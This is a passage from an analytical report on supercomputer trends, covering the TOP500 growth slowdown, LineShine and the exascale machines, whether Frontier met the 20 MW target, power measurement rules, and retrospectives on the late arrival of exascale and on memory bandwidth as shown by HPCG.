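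Competition for hardware is a likely second cause. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, links the record low in new systems to AI data centers taking up the supply of new equipment. Similarly, 翁 (2026), in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, reports that the TOP500's organizers see growth moving to AI factories, and from machines built for the largest single problems to machines that serve many users at once. This explanation fits the last few years well, but it can't account for the slowdowns of 2008 and 2013, which came long before companies began building AI clusters on this scale.

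### LineShine and the old trend line

To find how far the top of the list has fallen behind, one can start from Roadrunner's 1.026 petaflop/s in June 2008 and apply the old growth rate. November 2026 is 18.4 years later, so the line gives

1.026 × 10^15 × 1.91^18.4 ≈ 1.54 × 10^20 flop/s

or 154 exaflop/s. That is 70 times LineShine's speed.

| List | No. 1 system | Speed | Old trend, 1.91 a year | Trend divided by speed |
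|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2013 | Tianhe-2 | 33.9 petaflop/s | 26 petaflop/s | 0.8 |
| June 2018 | Summit | 122.3 petaflop/s | 663 petaflop/s | 5.4 |
| June 2022 | Frontier | 1.1 exaflop/s | 8.8 exaflop/s | 8 |
| June 2026 | LineShine | 2.198 exaflop/s | 117 exaflop/s | 53 |
| November 2026 | LineShine | 2.198 exaflop/s | 154 exaflop/s | 70 |

The exact multiple depends on the choice of line. A straight line from the first No. 1 system in 1993 through Roadrunner gives 74, because it is slightly steeper. The least-squares line through the June lists from 1993 to 2008 passes below Roadrunner and gives a little under 50. The multiple also grows by a few percent each month that nobody submits a faster machine.

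The shortfall looks smaller when measured in years. The old trend reached LineShine's speed in the spring of 2020, about six years before the machine did. Frontier was a little over three years behind the same trend. An error of a few years in a forecast's date can correspond to a factor of 50 in speed.

Moore's law provides a second reference line. Growth of 1.59 a year from Roadrunner's speed would have produced about 5.2 exaflop/s by November 2026, some 2.4 times LineShine's speed. The shortfall of 70 is therefore the product of two parts:

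70 ≈ 29 × 2.4

The factor of 29 is the growth beyond Moore's law that the list had before 2008 and then lost. The remaining factor of 2.4 is how far the top of the list has fallen behind Moore's law. Most of the error in the old forecasts therefore came from assuming that machines would keep getting larger as well as using better chips.

Some reports of a "Moore's law gap" use a different baseline. In June 2019 The Next Platform wrote that the No. 1 machine should already have been close to 500 petaflop/s and would have reached an exaflop/s by September 2020. That implies doubling in 15 months, or growth by a factor of about 1.74 a year, which is much closer to the list's own history than to 1.59. The article also said that the 500 machines together should have had about 4 exaflop/s instead of 1.56, and that the entry level should have been 2.5 petaflop/s. Seven years later the entry level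 was 2.66 petaflop/s.

### Machines that are not on the list

These rates describe only machines whose owners chose to submit a result. The best-known missing machines are Chinese. According to Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth*, China stopped submitting its fastest systems around 2021, after the United States restricted the company Sugon and the center in Wuxi that runs TaihuLight. Two machines that observers believe to be exascale, OceanLight (TaihuLight's successor) and Tianhe-3 (built by China's National University of Defense Technology), became known through papers submitted for the Gordon Bell Prize. By November 2022, HPCwire was reporting at least two Chinese exascale systems missing from the list.

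Jack Dongarra, one of the list's founders, has said for years that Chinese researchers told him they were not allowed to submit. On this account, their machines worked but were kept off the list to avoid attention from Washington. LineShine's owners may have felt freer to submit because the project reportedly received no public funding and its parts are all Chinese, so the United States has no foreign supplier to cut off. Addison Snell of the analyst firm Intersect360 Research said the disclosure surprised him more than the performance.

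The unlisted machines affect the date of exascale but hardly change the growth rates. If a Chinese system had entered the list at one exaflop/s in June 2021, the list would have reached exascale a year before Frontier, but still about two years later than the old trend predicted. The machine would have been 4.6 times slower than the trend for that month. Adding 6 exaflop/s of unlisted machines, a generous allowance, to the list's total performance for November 2026 raises its growth since 2018 from a factor of 1.39 a year to 1.44. To have grown by a factor of 1.91 a year over that period, the total would have to be about 280 exaflop/s.

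Only private AI clusters could fill a gap of that size. 翁, citing the research group Epoch AI, puts the world's installed AI computing power at the equivalent of more than 15 million Nvidia H100 accelerators. Each would need to deliver about 17 teraflop/s in FP64 to make up the missing 260 exaflop/s, and an H100 has a theoretical maximum of 67. But "H100 equivalents" measure AI arithmetic in short formats, and many of the chips behind that total have little or no FP64 hardware. Their owners also rarely run HPL on them, although Microsoft's Eagle, in seventh place, is an exception. The list supports the claim that growth in submitted FP64 machines slowed, but it can't show that growth in the world's computing as a whole did.

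Systems that do no scientific work also distort the list. TOP500 does not require such work, and cloud and internet companies have run HPL on parts of their ordinary clusters to add entries. In June 2019 The Next Platform complained that a growing number of listed machines did no scientific or AI work, and that companies had submitted them only to raise their countries' rankings. HPCwire attributed 27 of the 41 new systems in November 2022 to the manufacturer Lenovo, most of them cloud systems divided up to produce as many entries as possible. Such entries push slower scientific machines off the list and raise the speed at No. 500, so growth among scientific computers may have slowed more than the entry level suggested in those years. Dongarra advised looking at the top 100 or 200 instead. Between June and November 2026, the speed needed for the top 100 rose by 4 percent, from 21.85 to 22.74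 petaflop/s, while the entry level rose by 7 percent.

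## Measured power: whether the 20 MW target was met

Frontier met the target of 20 megawatts per exaflop/s, though the whole machine drew slightly more than 20 megawatts. On its first listed HPL run, in May 2022, it reached 1.102 exaflop/s on an average of 21.1 megawatts, or 19.1 megawatts per exaflop/s. Its energy efficiency was about 120 times Roadrunner's. Efficiency has improved much more slowly since then, and LineShine doubled Frontier's original speed by drawing twice the power.

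### Speed and power of the leading machines

The efficiencies below are HPL speed divided by average power during the run. Roadrunner's speed and power come from TOP500's *June 2008* (2008), Tianhe-2's from TOP500's *June 2013* (2013), and those for Summit and for Frontier's first entry from TOP500's June 2022 highlights. The rest come from TOP500's June 2026 highlights and remain current because the top ten did not change in November.

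| Machine | List | HPL speed (petaflop/s) | Power (MW) | GF/W | MW per exaflop/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roadrunner | June 2008 | 1.026 | 2.3 | 0.44 | 2,286 |
| Tianhe-2 | June 2013 | 33.9 | 17.8 | 1.90 | 526 |
| Summit | June 2022 | 148.6 | 10.1 | 14.7 | 68 |
| Fugaku | November 2026 | 442 | 29.9 | 14.8 | 68 |
| Frontier, first entry | June 2022 | 1,102 | 21.1 | 52.2 | 19.1 |
| Frontier, latest entry | November 2026 | 1,353 | 24.6 | 55.0 | 18.2 |
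| Aurora | November 2026 | 1,012 | 38.7 | 26.2 | 38.2 |
| El Capitan | November 2026 | 1,809 | 29.7 | 60.9 | 16.4 |
| JUPITER | November 2026 | 1,000 | 15.8 | 63.3 | 15.8 |
| LineShine | November 2026 | 2,198 | 42.2 | 52.1 | 19.2 |

Of the five exascale machines, only Aurora falls short of 50 GF/W, the efficiency needed for one exaflop/s on 20 megawatts. JUPITER became the first listed machine to deliver an exaflop/s on less than 20 megawatts in total, according to TOP500's *November 2025* (2025). LineShine entered the list four years after Frontier but is no more efficient than Frontier was when first listed.

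Some reports overstate Frontier's efficiency. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Frontier supercomputer debuts as world's fastest, breaking exascale barrier* (2022) gives it as 62.68 GF/W, which would put the whole machine at 17.6 MW, under the 20 MW target. The 62.68 GF/W figure is for a separate test system about the size of one Frontier rack.

### Readings of the target

Planners attached several conditions to the 20 MW target over the years, and Frontier met some of them. The figures below for Frontier's maximum power, memory and rack count come from *A Decade of Design To Reach Exascale for ModSim* (Geist, 2022).

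| Condition | Frontier in 2022 | Target | Met? | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPL power per exaflop/s on HPL | 19.1 MW | 20 MW | yes | the Green500 ranks by this ratio |
| Maximum power per exaflop/s of peak speed | 14.5 MW | 20 MW | yes | Geist, for Oak Ridge |
| Power of the whole machine on HPL | 21.1 MW | 20 MW | no | DARPA (2007), Department of Energy (2010) |
| Maximum power of the whole machine | 29 MW | 20 MW | no | sites planning their power supply |
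| HPL power with cooling, per exaflop/s | 19.7 MW | 20 MW | yes | sites budgeting for electricity |
| Date | 2022 | 2015 or 2018 | no | DARPA, Department of Energy |
| Memory | 9.2 petabytes | up to 64 petabytes | no | Department of Energy (2010) |
| Racks | 74 | 500 | yes | DARPA |

Power per exaflop/s on HPL is the best test of the technology. At the same efficiency, a Frontier about 5 percent smaller would have run at 1.04 exaflop/s on 20 megawatts. Frontier exceeded the limit because Oak Ridge bought a larger machine than that. A later upgrade made it faster and more efficient but raised its power to 24.6 megawatts.

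Total power matters more for a site's budget and electrical equipment, the original reasons for a limit. By that measure, the power used during HPL is less than a site must provide. Geist reports that Frontier averaged about 25 megawatts when running the mixed-precision test on the same 9,248 nodes (groups of processors that share memory). When that job started, the building had to handle a 20-megawatt surge in under five seconds.

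Oak Ridge calculated its figure of 14.5 megawatts per exaflop/s by dividing Frontier's maximum power of 29 megawatts by its peak speed of 2 exaflop/s. The DARPA panel's paper design and the department's 2010 plan also counted peak speed, but this is a lenient test. Aurora would pass it, because its HPL power divided by its peak speed is 19.5 megawatts per exaflop/s, even though it needs almost twice the target power for each exaflop/s it delivers on HPL. Counting operations in shorter number formats would be even more lenient. Frontier's mixed-precision run reached 6.86 exaflop/s, at 3.6 megawatts per exaflop/s.

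Cooling adds little to the power used at Oak Ridge, which cools Frontier with warm water at 32 °C. Geist gives the center's power usage effectiveness as 1.03, meaning that the whole facility draws 3 percent more power than its computing equipment. With this overhead counted, Frontier would have missed the target of 20 MW per exaflop/s at any site where the ratio was above 1.045. DARPA's 2007 limit excluded cooling, so a strict comparison should leave it out.

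Frontier missed the memory condition by the widest margin. It has about a seventh of the largest amount in the 2010 plan, and roughly what the DARPA panel thought necessary just to run HPL in a reasonable time. More memory would have drawn more power, so Frontier reached its efficiency partly by having less memory than planners had wanted.

Engineers therefore achieved the target efficiency in 2022, four years after the department's date. In 2018, Summit needed about 68 megawatts per exaflop/s, so efficiency was late as well as speed. A full exaflop/s machine that drew no more than 20 megawatts followed in 2025. No listed machine has fully met the 2010 plan, because none has combined that speed and power with 64 petabytes of memory.

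### How sites measure power

The TOP500 first published power figures in June 2008. It accepted only measurements made during HPL runs, since a manufacturer's power rating can be several times what a machine uses. Sites could measure part of a machine and scale up the result. They left out backup power supplies, water-cooling jackets around racks, and disks that the system did not need.

The TOP500 and Green500 later adopted common rules for measuring power. The EE HPC Working Group's *Energy Efficient High Performance Computing Power Measurement Methodology* defines three quality levels. At all three, the measurement covers the "core phase", the part of the run under test, and excludes most of the startup and cleanup.

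| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute nodes to measure | at least 40 kilowatts' worth, or a tenth of the machine | at least an eighth | all |
| Other parts | network, measured or estimated | everything the run uses, measured or estimated | everything the run uses, measured |
| Readings | average over the core phase | also the full run, and at least ten averages within the core phase | total energy, metered continuously |
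| Accuracy of the meter | 5% | 2% | 1% |

Very small machines must also meet additional minimums at the first two levels. On a very large machine, the 40-kilowatt option covers only a tiny sample. Frontier has more than 9,000 nodes, each drawing a little over 2 kilowatts, so measuring 18 of them would be enough for Level 1.

Most sites don't go beyond Level 1. In slides on the Green500, Feng (2021) counts 23 entries at Levels 2 and 3 in June 2018 and 42 in June 2021. According to the same slides, the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre wanted the list to accept only Level 3, which it found no harder than the other levels, while Fujitsu's Numazu plant considered Level 3 too demanding for its infrastructure.

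*Re-Visiting Power Measurement for the Green500* (Scogland, 2014) describes looser earlier rules, under which Level 1 required measuring only a sixty-fourth of the machine, without its network, for a fifth of the middle 80 percent of the core phase. Timing made little difference on older machines, whose power stayed nearly flat during HPL. But Piz Daint, a Swiss machine with graphics processors, averaged 874 kilowatts in the first fifth of its run and 698 in the last, against 833 overall. A site that measured late could therefore report a higher efficiency than the machine averaged over the whole run. The newer rules require readings throughout the core phase and include the network, which by some reports used 10 to 20 percent of a machine's power.

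Measured efficiency also depends on which parts of the system are included. In measurements of Germany's SuperMUC that Scogland presented, efficiency was 1.055 GF/W for the compute nodes alone, between 0.99 and 1.01 with the network included, and 0.887 with storage, cooling and power distribution added. Efficiency was thus 16 percent lower under Level 3 than under the old Level 1.

These differences matter for Frontier because its first entry exceeded 50 GF/W by only 4.5 percent, less than the meter error that Level 1 allows. The TOP500's summary tables do not give each machine's measurement level. If including storage, cooling and power distribution lowered Frontier's efficiency by about 11 percent, as it did SuperMUC's, its first entry would need about 21.5 megawatts per exaflop/s. The actual reduction is probably smaller because Oak Ridge's cooling overhead is low. El Capitan and JUPITER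 exceed 50 GF/W by 22 and 27 percent, so these differences don't affect whether they meet the target.

### Why small machines lead the Green500

The Green500 ranks the TOP500's machines by energy efficiency, and most of its leaders are small. Henri, at the Flatiron Institute in New York, led the Green500 in TOP500's *November 2022* (2022) with 65.09 GF/W. It ran at 2 petaflop/s and ranked 405th by speed. The current leader, KAIROS, achieves 73.28 GF/W and has slipped to 471st by speed (Günsch, *Green500*).

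Large machines lose some speed in coordinating their nodes. Frontier's test system and the full machine have the same kind of node, so a comparison shows the size of this loss:

| | Test system | Frontier, first entry |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes in the HPL run | 128 | 9,248 |
| HPL speed per node | 150 teraflop/s | 119 teraflop/s |
| Power per node | 2.41 kilowatts | 2.28 kilowatts |

Each node on the full machine was 21 percent slower but used only 5 percent less power. A node waiting for data from elsewhere does no arithmetic but still uses most of its power. Part of the gap arose because Frontier was new and still being tested; its efficiency later rose from 52.2 to 55.0 GF/W.

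In 2008, TOP500 declined to rank machines by efficiency because the ratio would always place small systems above larger ones of the same type, giving the false impression that the small systems were more useful for supercomputing. The effect is still visible in JUPITER and KAIROS, two machines from the same product line built with Nvidia's GH200 chips. JUPITER is more than 300 times as fast as KAIROS but 14 percent less efficient.

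Smaller systems are not always more efficient. In June 2022, France's Adastra used the same hardware design as Frontier and was 24 times slower, but its efficiency was slightly lower than Frontier's, at 50.0 GF/W.

Some Green500 scores also differ from speed divided by listed power. For KAIROS, that division gives 66 GF/W instead of 73.28, probably because sites can submit a separate run tuned for efficiency. For El Capitan and Frontier's first entry, the two figures match. Scores can also be out of date. Günsch reports that Poland's Helios GPU system nearly tripled its speed by November 2026 but its score stayed at 66.95 GF/W, which suggests that the score was still based on the smaller machine.

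### Efficiency on other programs

HPL reuses data heavily, which also makes machines look more efficient than they are on programs that reuse data less. Those programs use more energy per operation, partly because the machine keeps drawing power while its arithmetic units wait for data.

If Frontier drew its listed 24.6 megawatts while running HPCG, which solves sparse equations, its efficiency would be about 0.57 GF/W, or about one percent of its HPL efficiency. It may draw less power on HPCG, but no plausible saving would close that gap. Meeting the target on HPL therefore did not mean that a typical program could perform 10^18 useful operations a second on 20 megawatts.

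### Growth in efficiency before and after 2022

Efficiency grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year from 2008 to 2022, which means that it doubled every two years. From June 2022 to November 2026 it grew much more slowly:

| Series | June 2008 (GF/W) | June 2022 (GF/W) | November 2026 (GF/W) | Annual factor, 2008 to 2022 | Annual factor, 2022 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No. 1 on the TOP500 | 0.44 | 52.2 | 52.1 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
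| Most efficient system | 0.49 | 62.7 | 73.3 | 1.41 | 1.04 |
| Most efficient exascale machine | – | 52.2 | 63.3 | – | 1.04 |
| Average of the top ten | 0.25 | 25.7 | 50.6 | 1.39 | 1.17 |

The last average leaves out Microsoft's Eagle, which has no listed power. The top ten's average efficiency improved faster than that of the best machines because efficient new systems replaced old ones. In June 2022, China's Tianhe-2A still ranked ninth, at 3.3 GF/W. Replacing such machines raises the average even when new designs hardly improve, so this growth can't continue for long without better hardware.

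Choosing June 2022 as the dividing line exaggerates the slowdown somewhat, because efficiency had just jumped. The most efficient system reached 62.7 GF/W that month, up from the 39 GF/W that Geist gives for November 2021. All four systems above 50 GF/W on the June list used the same Hewlett Packard Enterprise design and the same AMD accelerators. With November 2021 as the dividing line, growth in the best efficiency still slowed sharply, from a factor of 1.39 a year before to 1.13 a year after.

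Changes in the measurement rules can't explain the slowdown. Even if stricter rules had lowered the 2022 figures by 16 percent, as in SuperMUC's case, the annual growth factor for efficiency from 2008 to 2022 would change by only about 0.02. At a factor of 1.04, efficiency doubles in about 18 years.

### How much speed came from more power

A machine's speed is its efficiency times its power, so a gain in speed is the product of the gains in those two. From Roadrunner to Frontier's first entry, speed grew 1,074-fold:

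1,074 ≈ 119 (efficiency) × 9.0 (power)

Because the gains multiply, their logarithms show how much each contributed. Efficiency accounts for 69 percent of the growth and power for 31 percent. The balance changed greatly along the way:

| From | To | Gain in speed | Gain in efficiency | Gain in power | Efficiency's share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roadrunner, 2008 | Tianhe-2, 2013 | 33 | 4.3 | 7.6 | 42% |
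| Tianhe-2, 2013 | Frontier, 2022 | 33 | 27 | 1.2 | 95% |
| Frontier, 2022 | LineShine, 2026 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | none |

Tianhe-2 kept the record on the old growth trend in 2013 mainly by drawing far more power than Roadrunner. By then, buyers who wanted to stay near 20 megawatts had little room to increase power further. The record rose by another factor of 33 over the next nine years with hardly any more power, but this rise took almost twice as long as the previous one. Power use varied in between, with Summit drawing only 10 megawatts and Fugaku 30.

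The two leading machines since 2022 have both used well over 20 megawatts. LineShine may be a poor guide to the best available technology because it relies entirely on Chinese parts. El Capitan, which has newer AMD chips than Frontier, is a better guide. It is 1.64 times as fast as Frontier was in 2022 and 1.17 times as efficient, and it uses 1.41 times as much power. Efficiency therefore accounted for 31 percent of the growth in speed and power for 69 percent, the reverse of their shares between Roadrunner and Frontier.

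## Retrospective studies: why exascale came late and what the next step needs

*Frontier vs the Exascale Report* (Kogge and Dally, 2022) compares Frontier with the clean-sheet design from DARPA's 2008 study. It puts Frontier seven years behind the study's goal of 2015 and four years behind the date given by extending the HPL curve. Chips good enough for an exaflop/s machine were on sale by 2018, but Kogge and Dally estimate that such a machine would have drawn about 67 megawatts.

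*Myths and Legends in High-Performance Computing* (Matsuoka, Domke and colleagues, 2023) reports that China's unlisted OceanLight reached 1.05 exaflop/s in spring 2021, using 35 megawatts. Counting it would shorten both delays by about a year.

Most of the people who have explained the delay took part in the work. Kogge chaired the DARPA panel. Dally drew up the panel's best design and now works for Nvidia, which made Summit's graphics processors (GPUs). AMD, which has published its own retrospective, made Frontier's chips, and Al Geist was chief technology officer of the Oak Ridge center that runs Frontier. They know the reasons for many decisions better than outsiders do, but they are judging their own work.

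### A Summit 6.7 times as large

Summit's efficiency of 14.7 GF/W equals the panel's estimate for its clean-sheet design. Kogge and Dally therefore asked what would have happened if Oak Ridge had simply bought more of it:

148.6 petaflop/s × 6.7 ≈ 1 exaflop/s

10.1 megawatts × 6.7 ≈ 68 megawatts

They round the power to 67 megawatts. The enlarged machine would have had about 31,000 nodes in 1,700 racks, and 185,000 GPUs. At the street price Dongarra gives, $10,000 each, the GPUs alone would have cost $1.85 billion, more than three times the price of Frontier. A government laboratory would have negotiated a discount, but it would also have had to buy the processors, memory and network. At the Department of Energy's figure of $1 million per megawatt-year, electricity would have added about $335 million over five years.

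Money was at least as great an obstacle to exascale as power in 2018. Both the price and the power of an exascale machine would have been three or four times what the department was prepared to accept, and the machine would have cost far more than its electricity.

At the efficiency of Tianhe-2, the fastest machine of 2013, an exaflop/s would have taken 526 megawatts, so DARPA's target date of 2015 could not practically be met. By 2018, a buyer with about $2 billion and a very large power supply could probably have bought an exaflop/s machine. The last four years of the delay were therefore partly a choice to wait for better chips, which reduced both the price and the power needed.

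Multiplying by 6.7 is somewhat optimistic because large machines lose speed coordinating their nodes. Summit's network also lets all nodes communicate at full speed at once, and extending it to 31,000 nodes would have been expensive.

The match with the 2008 design is partly a coincidence, because the two figures were counted differently. The panel's figure was for peak speed, and would have been about 29 GF/W by the TOP500's way of counting operations. If the design had reached the same share of its peak on HPL as Summit does, it would have delivered about 22 GF/W. Summit fell slightly short of that, although the paper design omitted several things that a real machine needs.

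### How Frontier uses less energy per operation

In its first listed run, Frontier was 3.5 times as energy-efficient as Summit. Smaller transistors helped, but less than they once would have. Kogge and Dally note that supply voltages have stopped falling, and that the spacing of wires in the lowest layer now limits how tightly engineers can pack circuits. Most of their explanation for the gain concerns changes in design.

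The largest change was the move to GPUs. Geist gives figures for four generations of Oak Ridge machines, dividing maximum power by peak speed:

| Machine | GPUs per processor | Nodes | MW per exaflop/s of peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaguar, 2009 | none | 18,688 | 3,043 |
| Titan, 2012 | 1 | 18,688 | 330 |
| Summit, 2018 | 3 | 4,608 | 65 |
| Frontier, 2022 | 4 | 9,408 | 14.5 |

The biggest single improvement, about ninefold, came when Titan introduced GPUs. A GPU saves energy by applying each instruction to many numbers at once. In Dally's paper design, four arithmetic units shared the energy of each instruction, which came to 3.6 pJ per operation. If 32 units shared the same instruction, it would use less than 0.5 pJ per operation. GPUs also run at lower clock rates than ordinary processors, which allows a lower voltage.

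Kogge and Dally concluded that the 2008 design had not gone far enough in this direction. Between Roadrunner and Frontier, total clock cycles per second across all cores grew about 14-fold, while operations per cycle grew more than 100-fold.

LineShine reaches 52 GF/W with CPUs alone because each core has wide circuits for multiplying matrices, so the saving doesn't require a GPU. Matsuoka and colleagues made a similar point earlier about Fugaku, which used long vectors and fast memory to match GPUs on many programs.

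Frontier also has far fewer nodes than the panel expected. The paper design had 223,872 processor chips and as many router chips, each with 64 ports. Frontier has 9,408 nodes, connected by 2,368 switches. Larger nodes reduce the data that must travel between them. Suppose a program divides a three-dimensional region into equal cubes, one per node, and neighboring nodes exchange data across the faces. The total area of the faces grows with the cube root of the number of cubes. Using 24 times fewer nodes therefore reduces the area by a factor of 24^(1/3), or about 2.9, which cuts this traffic by almost two-thirds. This could save considerable power, since links between racks would have used 11 megawatts in the paper design.

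Stacked memory shortens the most frequent long-distance data transfers, those between processor and memory. Frontier's GPUs have stacks of memory chips beside them in the same package, linked by many fairly slow connections. Short, slow connections use less energy per bit than long, fast ones. *Frontier* (2023), a paper on the machine's architecture, reports a peak bandwidth of 13.08 terabytes per second for the stacked memory in each node. That is 64 times the bandwidth of the node's ordinary memory, so programs run best when they keep their data in the stacks.

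Each GPU package also combines two computing chips, which AMD joined with tiny silicon bridges instead of making one large chip. Large chips are more likely to contain a defect, and manufacturers can't make a chip larger than their equipment can print. The links between the two chips in a package carry 200 gigabytes per second each way, while those between packages carry 50 or 100. Keeping traffic inside the package saves energy for the same reason that stacking memory does.

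Frontier's links between nodes are about twice as fast as the panel assumed. Its network cards connect directly to the GPUs, so data doesn't pass through the main processor. The network has the same "dragonfly" layout as the paper design, in which each tightly connected group of nodes links directly to every other group. This layout needs about half as many ports and cables as Summit's, but communication is less even. In tests, the bandwidth of a network card ranged from 3 to 17.5 gigabytes per second, depending on how much traffic had to leave its group.

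Liquid cooling made the dense packaging possible. The panel assumed at most 120 kilowatts per rack, while Frontier's racks can handle 400. The machine therefore fits into 74 racks (though each takes up more than twice the floor space of the panel's racks), and the shorter distances help limit the energy spent on communication. Water can also cool chips that draw 500 watts, which the panel had not expected.

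Kogge and Dally do not estimate how much each change saved, and the changes are hard to separate. For example, large nodes need large chips, which need liquid cooling.

### AMD's four designs

*A Research Retrospective on the AMD Exascale Computing Journey* (Loh, Schulte and colleagues, 2023) describes how AMD, which made Frontier's chips, tried to predict them ten years ahead. AMD started from a 2011 request by the Department of Energy, which wanted a machine in 2019 or 2020 that could reach an exaflop/s on 20 megawatts, and 300 petaflop/s on programs less regular than HPL.

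AMD's first design put a processor and several GPU layers in one package and gave it a peak of 12 teraflop/s. An exaflop/s would have taken

10^18 / (12 × 10^12) ≈ 83,334 packages

AMD expected that a real machine would need more than 100,000 nodes to sustain exascale speed, which left at most 200 watts for each node. Like the DARPA panel, AMD was planning for roughly ten times as many nodes as Frontier has, or more.

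| Year | Design | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Processor stacked on GPUs, with fast memory beside them and slower permanent memory outside | Heat, and a network for 100,000 nodes |
| 2014 | Standard server processor chips, with 16 layers of memory on top of each GPU chip | Memory makers did not get to 16 layers, and the memory trapped the GPU's heat |
| 2016 | Eight layers of memory on GPU chips, on a base that also contained circuits | Too complex to manufacture in time |
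| 2018 | A larger package with memory beside two big GPU chips | Customers could not choose the ratio of processors to GPUs |

For Frontier, AMD moved the CPU into a separate package from the GPUs. Loh and colleagues describe the resulting node as four copies of the 2018 design joined through one CPU. The CPU and GPUs still share one set of memory addresses, which the program had aimed for from the start. AMD also removed the GPU circuits that only draw images, leaving more of the chip for arithmetic.

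Several other ideas did not reach Frontier. AMD hoped to supplement ordinary memory with cheaper memory that keeps its contents without power. It asked the department's programmers to choose their most heavily used data for the fast memory, but this often helped little because the processor's caches already held those data. AMD's automatic methods for choosing the data worked well on average but were unacceptably slow for some programs. Processors built into memory chips and optical links built into processor packages were not ready in time. Loh and colleagues call some of this work "deferred successes", which assumes that it will eventually succeed.

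The general idea from 2012, GPUs with stacked memory close by, proved right, but AMD changed the physical arrangement in every later version. AMD was also too cautious about manufacturing. It expected 10-nanometer chips by 2019 or 2020, but Frontier's GPUs use a 6-nanometer process. Even though AMD was designing the product itself, it predicted the kind of machine much better than the details.

### Geist's four obstacles

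Geist attributes much of Frontier's success to the department's payments to manufacturers. He organizes his account around the four obstacles the DARPA panel named: power, data movement, reliability and parallelism.

How much Frontier improved on the power forecast of 2008 depends on which version of the forecast is used. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility quotes Geist as saying that even the panel's stripped-down design needed more than 150 megawatts. His 2022 slides give a range of 150 to 500 megawatts from studies in 2008, and the *Frontier* paper gives 68 to 155. The 155 figure matches the panel's heavyweight design, but that design would have reached only about 160 petaflop/s. Frontier's 19.1 megawatts per exaflop/s is a 26-fold improvement on 500 megawatts and a 3.5-fold improvement on Dally's design.

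Reliability turned out to be a smaller problem than planners had feared. Programs protect themselves against failures by saving a checkpoint, a copy of their current state, from which they can restart. Let *C* be the time needed to save one, *T* the time between checkpoints and *M* the average time between failures. The share of time lost is roughly

*C*/*T* + *T*/(2*M*)

The first term is the time spent saving, and the second is the work lost to failures, each of which wastes half an interval on average. The loss is smallest when *T* = √(2*CM*), and it then equals √(2*C*/*M*).

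In 2009 planners feared that an exascale machine would fail before a program could finish saving its state. Frontier's builders aimed for six hours between failures that stop a program, and put fast storage drives in every node. A program that fills the machine and saves 15 percent of its GPU memory needs about 180 seconds to write to central storage, but only about 20 seconds to write to the drives in the nodes. With six hours between failures, the formula gives these losses:

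| Where the program saves | Best interval | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| Central storage | 46 minutes | 13% |
| Drives in the nodes | 15 minutes | 4% |

With a failure every half hour and only central storage, the loss would be about 45 percent. The six-hour figure was a target rather than a measurement. A program also still needs occasional central copies in case a node and its drives fail together. *Application Failures and Machine Computational Efficiency* (2026) applies a more detailed model to usage data from Frontier. The model includes the effects of job size, failure rate and storage bandwidth.

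Exascale machines still needed about a billion simultaneous operations, as the panel had predicted. GPUs handle much of this parallelism internally, each with 1,000 to 10,000 operations under way, so programmers have to divide their work among thousands of nodes instead of a million. Many still had to reorganize their programs. In *Reflections on the Exascale Era*, Kothe (2023) describes a nuclear reactor simulation that followed each neutron from birth to death. On a GPU, units that had finished with short-lived neutrons waited for the others. The programmers regrouped the work so that all units handled the same kind of event at once, which made the simulation 4 to 10 times as fast.

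Geist was least confident about data movement. Stacked memory raised the bandwidth tenfold, but he concluded in his slides that "Frontier kicks the can down the road."

Kogge and Dally's assessment of the 2008 panel is similarly mixed. They credit it with predicting flat clock rates, many simple cores, stacked memory, data movement as the dominant use of energy, and the layout of Frontier's network. They say it did not foresee the combination of processors with accelerators, the width of GPU arithmetic, the rise of machine learning or how well engineers could cool large chips, and that it worried too much about reliability.

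Most of these misses made the panel too pessimistic about what would be possible later. Its main finding about 2015 still holds, because a machine for that year would have used the technology of 2013, which was insufficient.

### Memory, bandwidth and HPCG

DARPA's panel wanted a thousandfold gain over petascale machines in memory, memory bandwidth and network capacity as well as arithmetic. Frontier fell far short of this. Relative to speed, the memory of leading machines has fallen more than tenfold since 2008 and their memory bandwidth more than threefold. Frontier was 1,074 times as fast as Roadrunner, so its memory was at most about 110 times as large and its memory bandwidth at most about 360 times as high. Kogge and Dally call the increase "miserable". The *Frontier* paper attributes the shortfall to prices, which did not fall a thousandfold.

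Kogge (2011) gives the traditional goals for a balanced machine as one byte of memory and one byte per second of bandwidth for each operation per second. Frontier's first TOP500 entry had 0.008 bytes of memory for each operation per second. Its 9,408 nodes each have 13.08 terabytes per second of GPU memory bandwidth, for a total of 123 petabytes per second, or 0.11 bytes per operation.

The HPCG benchmark shows the effect on programs that can't reuse their data. It solves a sparse system of equations by improving a guess step by step. In each step, the machine reads every nonzero coefficient, uses it for one multiplication and one addition, and moves on to the next. A coefficient takes up 8 bytes, and its position typically another 4, so two operations need at least 12 bytes. Kogge and Dally put the total requirement at 8 to 10 bytes per operation. With 123 petabytes per second, Frontier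 should therefore reach between

123/10 = 12.3 and 123/8 = 15.4 petaflop/s

TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) lists Frontier at 14.05 petaflop/s. Its speed on this test depends almost entirely on memory bandwidth, and most of its arithmetic units are idle.

| Machine | HPL (petaflop/s) | HPCG (petaflop/s) | HPCG as a share of HPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2,198 | 22.00 | 1.0% |
| El Capitan | 1,809 | 17.41 | 1.0% |
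| Fugaku | 442 | 16.00 | 3.6% |
| Frontier | 1,353 | 14.05 | 1.0% |
| HPC7 | 572 | 5.95 | 1.0% |
| Aurora | 1,012 | 5.61 | 0.6% |

The scores here are from June 2026. TOP500 still listed LineShine first on HPCG in November, with 22.00 petaflop/s. JUPITER has no listed HPCG result. LineShine is five times as fast as Fugaku on HPL but only 1.4 times as fast on HPCG, where Fugaku still beats Frontier. An exaflop/s on HPCG would require 65 to 80 times Frontier's memory bandwidth.

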